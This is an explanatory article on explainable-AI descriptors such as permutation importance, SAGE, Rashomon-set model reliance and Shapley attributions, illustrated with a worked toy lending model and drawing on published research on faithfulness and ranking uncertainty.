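# Explanation descriptors for AI decisions: feature importance, decision paths, confidence scores and probability estimates

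## What an explanation descriptor is

An explanation descriptor is a compact output given as an explanation of an automated decision. Common kinds are a ranking of the inputs by importance, the path through a set of rules that led to the result, and a number for how sure the system is. A bank officer may see one beside a credit score and a doctor beside a suggested diagnosis, while a developer may compute thousands to look for faults in a system. The research field that produces them is called explainable AI (XAI). It grew out of the expert systems of the 1970s. One of these, MYCIN, was a research prototype for diagnosing blood infections that could list the hand-written rules that had contributed to a diagnosis. Systems that learn from data usually have no such rules to list, so explaining their decisions requires other methods.

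### Models, scores and decisions

In machine learning, a model is a procedure that takes a description of a case and returns an output, usually a number. The items in the description are called features, which for a loan application might include income and debt level. The number is called a score, and it often estimates a probability, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Somebody must also choose a threshold, the cut-off used to turn the score into a decision.

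An accurate explanation of a model's score can miss what determined the decision, because the decision may also depend on other factors. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) point out in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that predicting a default is different from refusing credit. A lender may accept somebody with a fairly high risk of default if the interest rate is high enough. A retailer choosing whom to send a promotion may multiply the probability of a purchase by its likely size, so the customers with the highest expected profit may not be the most likely to buy.

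A small invented lender makes the terms concrete. Its model has three yes/no features:

- M: the applicant missed a payment in the last year.
- D: the applicant has high debt.
- J: the applicant has spent less than a year in the current job.

Each of the three conditions holds for half of all applicants, independently of the others, so every combination of answers covers one eighth of the applicants. The score is the risk of default, and the lender refuses anyone whose risk is 0.50 or more.

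| Missed payment (M) | High debt (D) | Under a year in job (J) | Default risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.80 | refuse |
| yes | yes | no | 0.80 | refuse |
| yes | no | yes | 0.60 | refuse |
| yes | no | no | 0.20 | grant |
| no | yes | yes | 0.20 | grant |
| no | yes | no | 0.20 | grant |
| no | no | yes | 0.20 | grant |
| no | no | no | 0.20 | grant |

The risks in the eight rows add up to 3.20, so the average risk is 0.40. The running example is an applicant from the top row, who has missed a payment, carries high debt and started a new job within the year. The lender refuses this applicant, whose risk is 0.80.

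Two properties of the table will cause problems for some descriptors. First, the features interact. A short time in the job changes the risk only for people who have missed a payment and have low debt. Second, the lender refuses people at both 0.60 and 0.80, so an input can move the score between them without changing the decision.

Here the whole model fits on half a page, so anyone can check a descriptor against it. This quickly becomes impossible as features are added, because each additional yes/no feature doubles the number of rows in the table. With thirty features, the table would have more than a billion rows.

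### Where a descriptor comes from and how far it reaches

A local descriptor concerns one decision, such as the refusal at 0.80. A global descriptor concerns the model's behaviour over many decisions, such as which features it relies on across all applicants. Molnar's *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, recommends global methods mainly to developers who want to improve a model, and local methods for unusual cases. For example, a developer might examine the prediction with the largest error to find out whether the case was hard, the model was weak or the record was mislabelled. Understanding a model in general does not guarantee an explanation of each decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues observe that a set of rules approximating a whole model covers every decision the model might make, but is not designed to explain any particular one.

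Explanations also differ in where they come from. Some are built in, because the model is simple enough for a person to read the explanation directly from it. The usual example is a short decision tree, a series of yes/no tests that ends in an output. For other models, a separate procedure computes a post-hoc explanation after training. Many of these procedures don't use the model's internals. They alter a sample of data, collect the model's new predictions and aggregate the differences. A developer can therefore replace the model and keep the method, but the explanation adds a second layer of estimation on top of the model's own.

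The line between built-in and post-hoc explanations is not sharp. Molnar gives the example of linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A feature's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the features could be revealed. In linear regression, this equals the feature's weight times its value, minus the average of that product over the data. Textbooks normally class Shapley values as post-hoc, but here they can be calculated directly from the data and the weights of a model generally considered readable.

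### Four questions about one decision

Suppose the refused applicant asks for an explanation. The request could mean at least four things, and the usual descriptors divide among them.

| Question | Descriptor | What it would give the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs mattered? | Feature importance (global), feature attribution (local) | A ranking of the three features, or a share of the score for each |
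| By what route did the model reach its output? | Decision path; for a language model, its written reasoning | The sequence of tests or steps that ended in 0.80 |
| How likely is the outcome? | Probability estimate, confidence score | The figure 0.80 |
| How well supported is that probability? | A range around the estimate, or the spread among several models | Whether 0.80 might as easily have been 0.65 |

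Knowing which inputs mattered does not show the path a program took to its decision. One program could check missed payments first and another could check debt first, and both could reproduce all eight rows of the table.

Probability estimates and confidence scores are easy to confuse because both express likelihood. A probability estimate indicates how likely an event is, here a default, while a confidence score indicates how likely the system's own answer is to be right. Suppose the lender's software predicts whichever outcome is more likely and reports its confidence. It would predict default for the refused applicant with confidence 0.80, and repayment for an applicant with a 0.20 risk of default, also with confidence 0.80. Either number is useful only if it agrees with observed frequencies, a property called calibration.

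The same probability can rest on very different amounts of data. Six defaults among ten past applicants and six thousand among ten thousand both give an estimate of 0.60, but a few more records could easily overturn the estimate from the smaller sample. In *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020) distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome. Some applicants with identical answers will repay and others will not, and more records of the same kind will not change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data to determine the model, and it shrinks as records accumulate. Most models express aleatoric uncertainty through their output probabilities, but few express epistemic uncertainty, so a system that prints a probability next to every decision often does not show how much data supports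 that probability.

A probability may not explain anything. Bhatt and colleagues treat uncertainty as a form of transparency that complements explanation, because reasons for a model's behaviour may not be enough for people to judge whether the model is wrong or lacks the knowledge for the task. Practitioners made a similar point in *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020). A medical model should be less certain about rare diseases than about common ones, and a clinician could use that information alongside an explanation, but uncertainty is hard to measure well. It is convenient to call all of these outputs descriptors, since people receive them as accounts of a decision. However, they cannot replace one another, because a figure of 0.80 does not include the reasons for a decision, and someone given only a ranking of features would not know how probable the outcome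 was.

Other researchers have categorized explanations differently. *Questioning the AI* (2020) introduced the XAI Question Bank, which matches questions users might ask about an AI system with methods that can answer them. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) lists the bank's main categories as input, output, performance, how, why, why not, what if, "how to be that" and "how to still be this". *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021), a later guide built on the bank, places the uncertainty of a single prediction under performance, along with the model's overall accuracy. That grouping may be good enough for a product designer, but it doesn't help the refused applicant distinguish the model's general record, the probability in this case and the evidence behind that probability.

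The question bank also has categories that none of the four questions covers. "How to be that" asks what change, often the smallest one, would bring a different result. The answer is a counterfactual explanation, which Fernández-Loría and colleagues define as a set of inputs whose change alters the decision, with no smaller part of the set being enough. They give the example of a person who has learned that income and loan amount weighed most in a credit refusal, but still does not know whether changing one of them would have secured the loan, or whether even changing both would have failed. Another kind of explanation presents similar past cases. Molnar notes that if an image classifier works by finding the most similar images on file and returning their most common label, showing those images explains the prediction completely. A lender could likewise show how earlier applicants with the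 same three answers had fared.

### What else an explanation may contain

All of this is still technical information, and a person on the receiving end may want more. ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI* is guidance for British organisations on this subject. The ICO, or Information Commissioner's Office, was the UK's data protection regulator until the Information Commission took over its functions on 30 September 2026, a change the government announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The guidance is under review, but its classification remains useful. One part of it, ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, distinguishes six types:

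- rationale: the reasons for the decision, in accessible language
- responsibility: who develops and manages the system, and whom to contact for a human review
- data: what data went into the decision, and how
- fairness: the steps against bias, and whether the person received equitable treatment
- safety and performance: the steps that keep the system accurate, reliable, secure and robust
- impact: the effects on the individual and on society

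Each type has one side about how the organisation runs the system and another about the particular result. In the rationale type alone, the result side has four items: the technical rationale (how the model's variables and rules turned inputs into an output), a check that the system works to its specification, a translation into everyday language, and an account of how a statistical result applies to this individual. Feature rankings and decision paths belong to the technical rationale, and confidence intervals and error bars appear under safety and performance. The refused applicant could receive every descriptor in the table of questions and still not know whom to ask for a review.

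### Faithfulness and plausibility

A descriptor can also be clear and relevant but wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on language processing, distinguishes two qualities that the literature often confuses. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. The paper's example is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then comments on a separate model's decisions. Its comments read like a person's, but they aren't based on what the model did.

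The authors worry about cases with serious consequences, such as a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, since a visibly poor one would at least put the judge on guard. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model was correct. Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing the words an explanation highlights with the words human annotators marked, which tests agreement with people without checking the explanation against the model.

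A useful explanation is also not necessarily faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their own results would improve, even though the highlights had no connection with how the system reached its answers. Asking people to rate faithfulness directly fails too, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

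So researchers test faithfulness indirectly, and Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions under the tests in use.

1. Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If the explanation is itself a simple model, a researcher can therefore count how often it agrees with the original. A method also fails if it gives different explanations for two models with identical outputs.
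2. A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The matching test alters an input slightly and checks that the explanation does not jump while the output stays put.
3. Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. On this basis a researcher can erase the parts that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the decision changes.

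The loan model shows that these assumptions can be unreliable. The two programs that check missed payments and debt in different orders have identical outputs. Under the first assumption, a method that reported their different routes would therefore count as unfaithful, even though each report would be true. The assumption suits the question of which inputs mattered much better than the question of which route the program took. The independence assumption fails because the effect of a new job depends on the other two answers.

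Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even when a model has built-in explanations, the claim that it is "inherently interpretable" needs checking. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language networks that assigns weights to the words of the input. Several researchers treated those weights as an explanation until others questioned how well they reflected the network's reasoning. A short decision tree is easy to check because a person can run it by hand.

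Every explanation simplifies, so nearly all of them will fail a strict pass-or-fail test if the tester looks long enough for a counter-example. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose judging faithfulness by degree, since a method may be faithful enough for one task or one region of inputs and not for another. That seems right, but it depends heavily on the tests, and these have not converged. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, reports that the tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, and that their results can vary across tasks and models. The problem is worst for language models that explain their own answers. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) describes these self-explanations as plausible by default because of how developers train the models, and finds that most evaluations of them also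 measure plausibility.

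## Feature importance rankings for a whole model

A feature importance ranking orders a model's inputs by how much they matter across many cases. Developers use such rankings to decide which data to measure carefully, or to check whether a model relies on something it shouldn't, such as a proxy for race. Several procedures can produce a ranking, and they measure different quantities, so calling a feature "the most important" means little without naming the procedure.

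### Permutation importance

A widely used procedure comes from Breiman's *Random Forests* (2001), a paper on models that combine the votes of many decision trees. It works on any model:

1. Run the model on cases with known outcomes and measure its error.
2. Shuffle the values of one feature among the cases and leave everything else in place.
3. Run the same model on the altered data and measure the error again.
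4. Subtract the first error from the second. The difference is the importance of that feature.

Shuffling the missed-payment column still leaves half the applicants with a missed payment, but it removes the column's connection with who defaulted. The method takes little computation because the model doesn't have to be retrained. Breiman tested each tree on cases not used to build it.

Suppose the lender's risks are the true ones, and error is the squared difference between the risk and the outcome, with 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. The average error is 0.17 before any shuffling, because applicants with the same true risk can have different outcomes. Shuffling M gives each applicant a random answer, which is wrong half the time. A wrong answer changes the risk by 0.60 for applicants with high debt, by 0.40 for those with low debt and a new job, and by nothing for those with low debt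 and an older job. Over the four combinations of debt and job, the squared changes are 0.36, 0.36, 0.16 and 0, which average 0.22. Since only half the answers are wrong, the importance of M is half of that, or 0.11. The same calculation gives 0.05 for D and 0.02 for J.

This calculation uses a proof in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) that, with squared error and a perfect predictor, permutation importance equals the average squared change in the prediction. The result also applies to the lender because the risks are true on average, so the remaining noise in the outcomes cancels out.

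The importance scores also depend on the error measure. If the lender instead treats each refusal as a forecast of default and counts wrong forecasts, the error rate is 22.5% before shuffling. Shuffling M, D and J raises it by 20, 7.5 and 5 percentage points, respectively. The order is the same, but debt now matters only 1.5 times as much as time in the job, down from 2.5 times.

Breiman's clearest example used the votes of 435 members of the US Congress on 16 issues to predict their party. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error, which ranked it as the most important feature. A model given only that vote had an error of 4.3%, about the same as a model given all 16.

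### What the other measures rank

Software for tree models often reports split-based importance instead. Each time a tree splits the training cases by a feature, the cases in each branch become more alike, and the method credits that improvement to the feature. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, note that such measures can favour features with many possible split points. A numerical feature such as income can be split in far more places than a yes/no feature, which gives it more chances to fit noise.

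Split-based importance also depends on the order of the tests. A tree that checks M, then D, then J reproduces the lender's table and gives the three features 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. Another tree with the same outputs checks debt first and gives them 0.05, 0.01 and 0.01. Permutation importance is the same for both trees because it uses only their outputs.

A third approach, usually called leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), is to remove a feature, train a new model without it, and measure how much the error increases. Because the new model can use the remaining features to compensate, LOCO measures what the removed feature adds to the information in the others. In the loan example, the best model without M has an error 0.055 higher than the original, half the increase found by permutation. The increase is smaller because the new model predicts an average over the possible values of M, while the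 original model treats the shuffled values as correct.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee proposed SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE) in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020). SAGE starts from the error of a model that always predicts the average, then gives each feature a Shapley value based on how much it reduces the error. *iSAGE* (2023) explains that these values add up to the model's total improvement over predicting the average. For the lender that total is 0.07, of which M accounts for 0.047. Averaging over the orders in which features can be added divides the effect of interactions among the features, which removing a single feature cannot do. But a high SAGE value is not necessarily a reason to select a feature for a new model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which the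 standard Shapley rules do not yield a suitable subset.

Another common ranking is built from explanations of single predictions. Software computes each feature's Shapley value for every applicant's score, ignores the sign, and averages the values across applicants. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) point out in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* that this average, unlike SAGE, doesn't require outcomes. It therefore ranks features by how much they change the score, whether or not they make predictions more accurate, so a feature that changed scores at random could still rank high.

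| Measure | What it ranks features by | M | D | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Rise in the fixed model's error after shuffling | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Split-based (tree testing M, D, J in turn) | Improvement at the tree's splits on the feature | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Retraining (LOCO) | Rise in error of the best model without the feature | 0.055 | 0.025 | 0.01 |
| SAGE | Share of the total reduction in error | 0.047 | 0.017 | 0.006 |
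| Average absolute Shapley value | Typical size of the feature's effect on a score | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

All five measures rank the features in the same order, partly because the features happen to be independent and one of them dominates. They disagree on how much more important one feature is than another. M is four times as important as J by the last measure and about eight times by SAGE. None of the numbers indicates direction either, so the table doesn't show whether a missed payment raises or lowers the risk.

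### When features are correlated

Suppose the lender's database holds the missed-payment record twice, as M and as an exact copy, M2. Model A reads M and ignores the copy. Model B reads the copy and ignores M. Model C averages the scores of A and B. All three give every real applicant the same score, so they are equally accurate. Their permutation importances are very different:

| Feature | Model A | Model B | Model C |
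|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.11 | 0 | 0.0275 |
| M2 (copy of M) | 0 | 0.11 | 0.0275 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| J | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

M ranks first in model A and last in model B. Debt ranks first in model C because a wrong value in one copy moves the score only half as far, and squaring the error cuts the effect to a quarter. Each column correctly describes its own model, but a reader who took any of them as a fact about lending would be misled.

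Breiman found a milder version of this in medical data on diabetes. Variable 2 ranked first in importance and variable 8 ranked second. A forest using only variable 2 had an error of 29.7%. Adding variable 8 lowered the error only to 29.4%, while adding the lower-ranked variable 6 lowered it to 26.4%. Variable 8 added little because it carried some of the same information as variable 2. It still ranked high because the full forest used both variables, so shuffling either one raised the error.

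Correlation causes a second problem, because shuffling one feature creates cases that could not exist. Shuffling M but not M2 produces applicants who both did and did not miss a payment. In Hooker and Mentch's example, a model with features for sex and pregnancy has to predict outcomes for pregnant men. Borgonovo and colleagues mention retired children. The training data contains no such cases, so the measured importance depends partly on how the model happens to extrapolate.

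Hooker and Mentch tested how much this matters using simulated data in which they knew the right answer. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features had the same weight, and the researchers varied the correlation between two of them, x1 and x2. With no correlation, random forests, neural networks and linear models all ranked the features correctly. With a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks placed x1 and x2 above the other three with the same weight, and often above a feature whose weight was 20% larger. The linear models still ranked the features correctly. The distortion therefore required both correlated features and a flexible model, a combination that is very common in practice.

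A smaller simulation shows how this happens. The outcome depended on x1 alone, while x2 was irrelevant but closely correlated with it. On a plot of x1 against x2, the real cases clustered along a diagonal, and shuffling scattered them over the whole square. In the corners with no real cases, the forest's trees based their predictions on real cases from one end of the diagonal or the other, so the predictions changed with x2 and the irrelevant feature appeared important. Most people who ask for a ranking want to know about actual cases, and none fall in those corners, although one could defend the measure because the forest does respond to x2 there.

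### Conditional alternatives and their cost

One remedy is to replace a feature's value only with values that are plausible given the other features. Another is to retrain the model, either without the feature or with a shuffled version of it, so that the model never predicts outside its data. Hooker and Mentch found that these alternatives agreed on the order of the features in their simulation. They also found that, on real records of hourly bicycle rentals, temperature looked important under Breiman's measure but quite unimportant under a retraining measure. An analyst who chose features using Breiman's ranking might have kept temperature and dropped the year, possibly harming later work.

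Retraining requires at least one new model per feature. Conditional shuffling avoids that but needs a second model of how each feature depends on all the others. Hooker and Mentch could calculate this dependence exactly because they had designed the data. Analysts working with real records can very rarely do so.

One approximation is to predict the feature from the others and shuffle only the prediction errors, but Borgonovo and colleagues show that this too can produce points outside the range of the data. To prevent this, they convert each feature to a bell-curve scale, shuffle the errors there, and convert back, which keeps every value within the observed range. Their proof that the altered data have the right distribution assumes that the features depend on one another as they would in a multivariate normal distribution (a Gaussian copula). *Model-agnostic Feature Importance and Effects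 with Dependent Features* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) instead uses subgroups of cases so that people can understand what the importance is conditional on, which is hard when the condition is all other features at once.

These methods also measure something different, namely how much a feature adds when the model already has the others. If the lender has both M and its copy, M2, neither adds anything given the other, so conditional shuffling and retraining give both an importance of zero in all three models, and debt moves to the top. That result is right for a lender deciding whether to keep paying for M2, but badly wrong as a description of what drives the scores. Hooker and Mentch regard removing pairs of features together and retraining as the most reliable check they know. For the lender, removing M and M2 together gives the pair an importance of 0.055, which puts the missed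 payment back in first place. However, the analyst has to suspect the right group of features in advance, and the number of possible groups grows very quickly with the number of features.

### Ranges over many good models

Models A, B and C are an extreme case of the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. The name comes from Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses describe one event differently. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) addresses this by reporting a range of importance instead of a single value.

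They define model reliance as the error after scrambling a feature divided by the error before. A value of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature, and 2 means scrambling doubles the error. They then choose a reference model and a tolerance, and collect into a "Rashomon set" every model of a given type whose expected error exceeds the reference model's by no more than the tolerance. Model class reliance is the interval between the lowest and highest reliance in this set.

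For the lender, scrambling M raises model A's error from 0.17 to 0.28, a reliance of 1.65. Model B's reliance on M is 1.00. Across all weighted averages of the two models, reliance on M therefore ranges from 1.00 to 1.65, while reliance on D stays at 1.29 and on J at 1.12. A good model may rely on M more than on any other feature, or not at all. Every model in this class relies on D and J, because they have no substitutes.

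Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The company's model is secret, so they used criminal records from Broward County, Florida, to fit flexible models that imitated its scores. They measured how much the good imitations relied on race, sex and possible proxies for them, and concluded from the range that these were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one good imitation relies on those features as much as COMPAS does. It also doesn't rule out that they have a substantial influence on the score.

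The range can be hard to find because it requires searching through every good model of the chosen type. Fisher and colleagues give procedures for linear models and for a more flexible family called kernel models, but describe the calculation for neural networks as an open problem. Separate ranges for each feature also hide trade-offs, such as that a model that ignores M must use M2. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) keeps that information by recording each good model's reliance on all features together. Even with many models, the results still depend on the data. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports that existing importance measures computed over a Rashomon set are unstable.

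### How certain is a rank?

A model's feature ranking can change with the sample of cases used to compute it, even if the model stays the same. In *Confident Feature Ranking*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2023) ranked the features of one bicycle rental model by average absolute Shapley value, using 1,000 separate samples of 50 cases. One order appeared in 69.4% of the samples and another in 29.1%, with the features for month and working day in different positions. An analyst with only one sample would not have seen this variation.

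The researchers' remedy is a confidence interval for each rank. The method compares every pair of features with a statistical test, adjusts for the large number of tests, and counts each feature's clear wins and losses. If a feature among ten clearly beats four others and clearly loses to two, its true rank is somewhere from third to sixth. In simulations, the intervals were often wider than necessary, because they were meant to cover all the true ranks 90% of the time but did so almost 100% of the time. They can also be very wide at the bottom of a long list. In a dataset with 118 features, 31 had an importance of zero, and the interval for each covered all 31 of the lowest places.

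Goldwasser and Hooker instead test a ranking from the top down. Their procedure tests whether the first feature really beats all the rest, then whether the second beats those below it, and stops at the first failure. It reports how many top places the data support. The procedure applies to global rankings, but they tested it on explanations of single predictions, where random sampling in the calculation adds noise. On a German credit dataset, allowing a 5% chance of error, it could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the cases tested.

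Both kinds of result can treat the trained model as fixed, but training adds its own uncertainty. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, repeatedly split public datasets into training and test sets, trained models on each split and compared the resulting interpretations, including feature rankings. The interpretations were often unstable, and noticeably less stable than the predictions. No method was the most stable across all the datasets. More accurate models did not have more stable interpretations, so a good test score is not evidence that the ranking is sound. Stability is only a minimum requirement, since a biased method can return the same wrong order every time.

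An analyst can account for variation from training by retraining the model many times. Neuhof and Benjamini did this with criminal records, training each model on 3,000 cases. The models had nearly the same accuracy, about 88%, but the feature ranks were still uncertain with only ten models. Using forty made the ranks more certain but took four times as much training.

### Importance to a model, to prediction and in the world

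A statement such as "missed payments matter most" can be a claim about the fitted model, about prediction in general, or about cause and effect. Permutation importance supports the first kind of claim, so it is the right evidence for an auditor who wants to know what the lender's current software responds to. M's score of zero in model B is a true finding about that model.

Missed payments may still help to predict default despite that zero, because a feature's predictive value in general depends on its relationship to the outcome, not on any one model. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, give the example of doctors deciding which patient attributes to consider before prescribing a risky drug. The doctors need to know how those attributes relate to patients' outcomes, and one model's use of them is a poor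 substitute. Estimating this kind of importance is harder because the true relationship is unknown. If an analyst uses a fitted model instead, its errors bias the result and make ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. Whitehouse and colleagues derive corrections that allow valid intervals for the average absolute Shapley value.

Even a perfect measure of predictive value would not establish a causal effect. Suppose irregular income causes both missed payments and defaults. A missed payment then predicts default very well, and deleting it from the refused applicant's file would cut the score from 0.80 to 0.20. But the applicant's income would still be irregular, and the real chance of default would not change. Fisher and colleagues show that, for a yes/no feature, model reliance has a mathematical link to causal effects. Using that link requires the usual assumptions of causal inference,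 above all that no unmeasured factor influences both the feature and the outcome. Irregular income is such a factor here. To find out whether helping customers pay on time would reduce defaults, a lender would have to run a trial or collect data on the likely common causes.

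## Feature attributions for a single decision

To explain why one applicant has a risk score of 0.80, a feature attribution gives each feature a positive or negative number for its share in that score. A ranking of features over all applicants does not explain an individual score. Many attribution methods build on the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members.

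### The Shapley formula and its rules

Each member of the venture receives the average rise in the proceeds on joining, taken over every possible order. In a model, the features are the members and the expected score is the proceeds. For any set S of features, v(S) is the score to expect when one knows only the applicant's values for those features. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

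φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum is over every set S of features that excludes feature i. The first bracket is the proportion of orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is the change in the expected score when i is added to S.

Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy four rules:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the difference between the actual score and the score expected with nothing known.
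- Symmetry: two features that change the expected score equally in every combination get equal attributions.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the expected score gets zero.
- Linearity: if a score is the sum of two models' scores, a feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions in the two models.

The version most people use is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and justified with a slightly different set of rules. Under one of these, consistency, a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features.

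### The refused applicant in full

The lender's three features are independent, so each expected risk is the average of the table rows that match the known answers. For example, the four rows with a missed payment have risks of 0.80, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.20, so the expected risk given M alone is 0.60.

| Known about the applicant | Expected risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 |
| M | 0.60 |
| D | 0.50 |
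| J | 0.45 |
| M and D | 0.80 |
| M and J | 0.70 |
| D and J | 0.50 |
| All three | 0.80 |

Three features can be revealed in six orders. Each row below shows one order, and each feature's credit is the change in expected risk when it is revealed.

| Order | M | D | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, D, J | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| M, J, D | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| D, M, J | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| D, J, M | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
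| J, M, D | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| J, D, M | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average | +0.258 | +0.108 | +0.033 |

Before rounding, the averages add up to 0.40, the difference between the applicant's risk of 0.80 and the average risk of 0.40. The missed payment accounts for nearly two thirds of that difference.

J has an attribution of +0.033 because learning about the new job raises the expected risk while the debt is still unknown. A longer time in the job would not have lowered this applicant's risk, since anybody with a missed payment and high debt has a risk of 0.80 regardless of time in the job.

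### The choice of baseline

An attribution divides up a difference, so it depends on what the applicant is compared with. This reference case or population is the baseline. The same person, with the same score from the same model, gets very different attributions as the baseline changes:

| Baseline | Its risk | M | D | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.40 | +0.258 | +0.108 | +0.033 |
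| All applicants with a missed payment | 0.60 | 0 | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| One applicant with none of the three conditions | 0.20 | +0.367 | +0.167 | +0.067 |
| One applicant with a missed payment only | 0.20 | 0 | +0.40 | +0.20 |

If the comparison group is people who have all missed a payment, the applicant's missed payment gets no attribution, because everyone in the group has one. The last row would suit an applicant who wants to know why the lender accepted a neighbour who had also missed a payment. All four rows are correct, so an attribution is incomplete unless it is reported with its baseline.

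*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists common baselines, including a row of zeros, the population average, a sample of the training data and, for images, a blurred copy. A row of zeros is convenient but can be a strange comparison for a loan, since an income of zero is not a neutral value.

### Filling in the unknown features

There are two common ways to define the expected score v(S), and they can give different results when features are correlated. The marginal approach, which some papers call interventional, keeps the applicant's known values and takes the unknown ones from other applicants drawn at random. The conditional approach, also called observational, draws only on applicants who share the known values. The two approaches give the same attributions for the lender's three features because those features are independent.

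They differ once the database also holds M2, the exact copy of the missed-payment record. Suppose the lender uses model A, which reads M and ignores M2:

| Approach | M | M2 | D | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | +0.258 | 0 | +0.108 | +0.033 |
| Conditional | +0.121 | +0.121 | +0.121 | +0.038 |

Under the conditional approach, the copy gets as much credit as the original, even though the model never uses it. Anyone who learns M2 also learns M, so whichever comes first raises the expected risk and the other adds nothing. Debt's attribution, which was well below that of the missed payment, now equals it. The conditional figures are the same for models A, B and C, because each real applicant gets the same score from all three. The marginal approach distinguishes the models, and for model B it moves the whole +0.258 from M to M2.

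Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional approach but used the marginal one as an approximation, because it is much easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal approach is the right definition. They distinguish a person's actual characteristics from the values entered into the program. To find out what an input does, one sets it to a value, lets the other inputs vary as they usually do, and averages the results. That average is the marginal expectation, and computing it requires no theory about what causes what outside the computer. They worried that other researchers were trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectation more accurately, when they considered it the wrong quantity to estimate.

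Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, explain how a method can credit an unused feature despite its dummy rule. The rule applies to v, the table of expected scores, and M2 does change those scores. It therefore doesn't guarantee zero credit for a feature the model ignores, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model uses a feature the lender had deliberately removed. In the paper's test on diabetes data, a linear model ignored seven of its ten features, and the conditional approach gave all seven non-zero attributions.

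One argument for the conditional approach is that the marginal approach, like permutation importance, can run the model on descriptions of people who could not exist. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) also cites an argument that only the conditional approach is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. *InstaSHAP* (2025) argues that marginal and single-baseline methods put too much weight on the model's algebra and too little on the statistics of the data. The conditional approach can also give credit to features the model doesn't use, which can reveal that the model depends indirectly on a sensitive characteristic through features that correlate with it.

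Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each side is right for a different purpose, and they tested both:

- For loans, they trained a model on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by attribution. They then set up to ten features, in that order, to the average value. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking.
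- For genetics, they took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. A sparse linear model picked a few genes from each correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 true genes, because it spread credit to correlated genes the model had passed over.

The loan result is less independent than it looks. In a linear model, the marginal attribution is the amount by which the model's output changes when a feature moves to its average, so the marginal ranking does well on this test by definition. Janzing and colleagues' experiments have a similar weakness, since they treat the marginal formula for linear models as the correct answer. The two approaches still suit different purposes. A refused applicant who asks what the lender's software responded to needs the marginal approach, while a scientist looking for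 genes worth testing may prefer the conditional one. In the genetics case, Chen and colleagues got similar results with marginal attributions by using a model that itself spreads weight over correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

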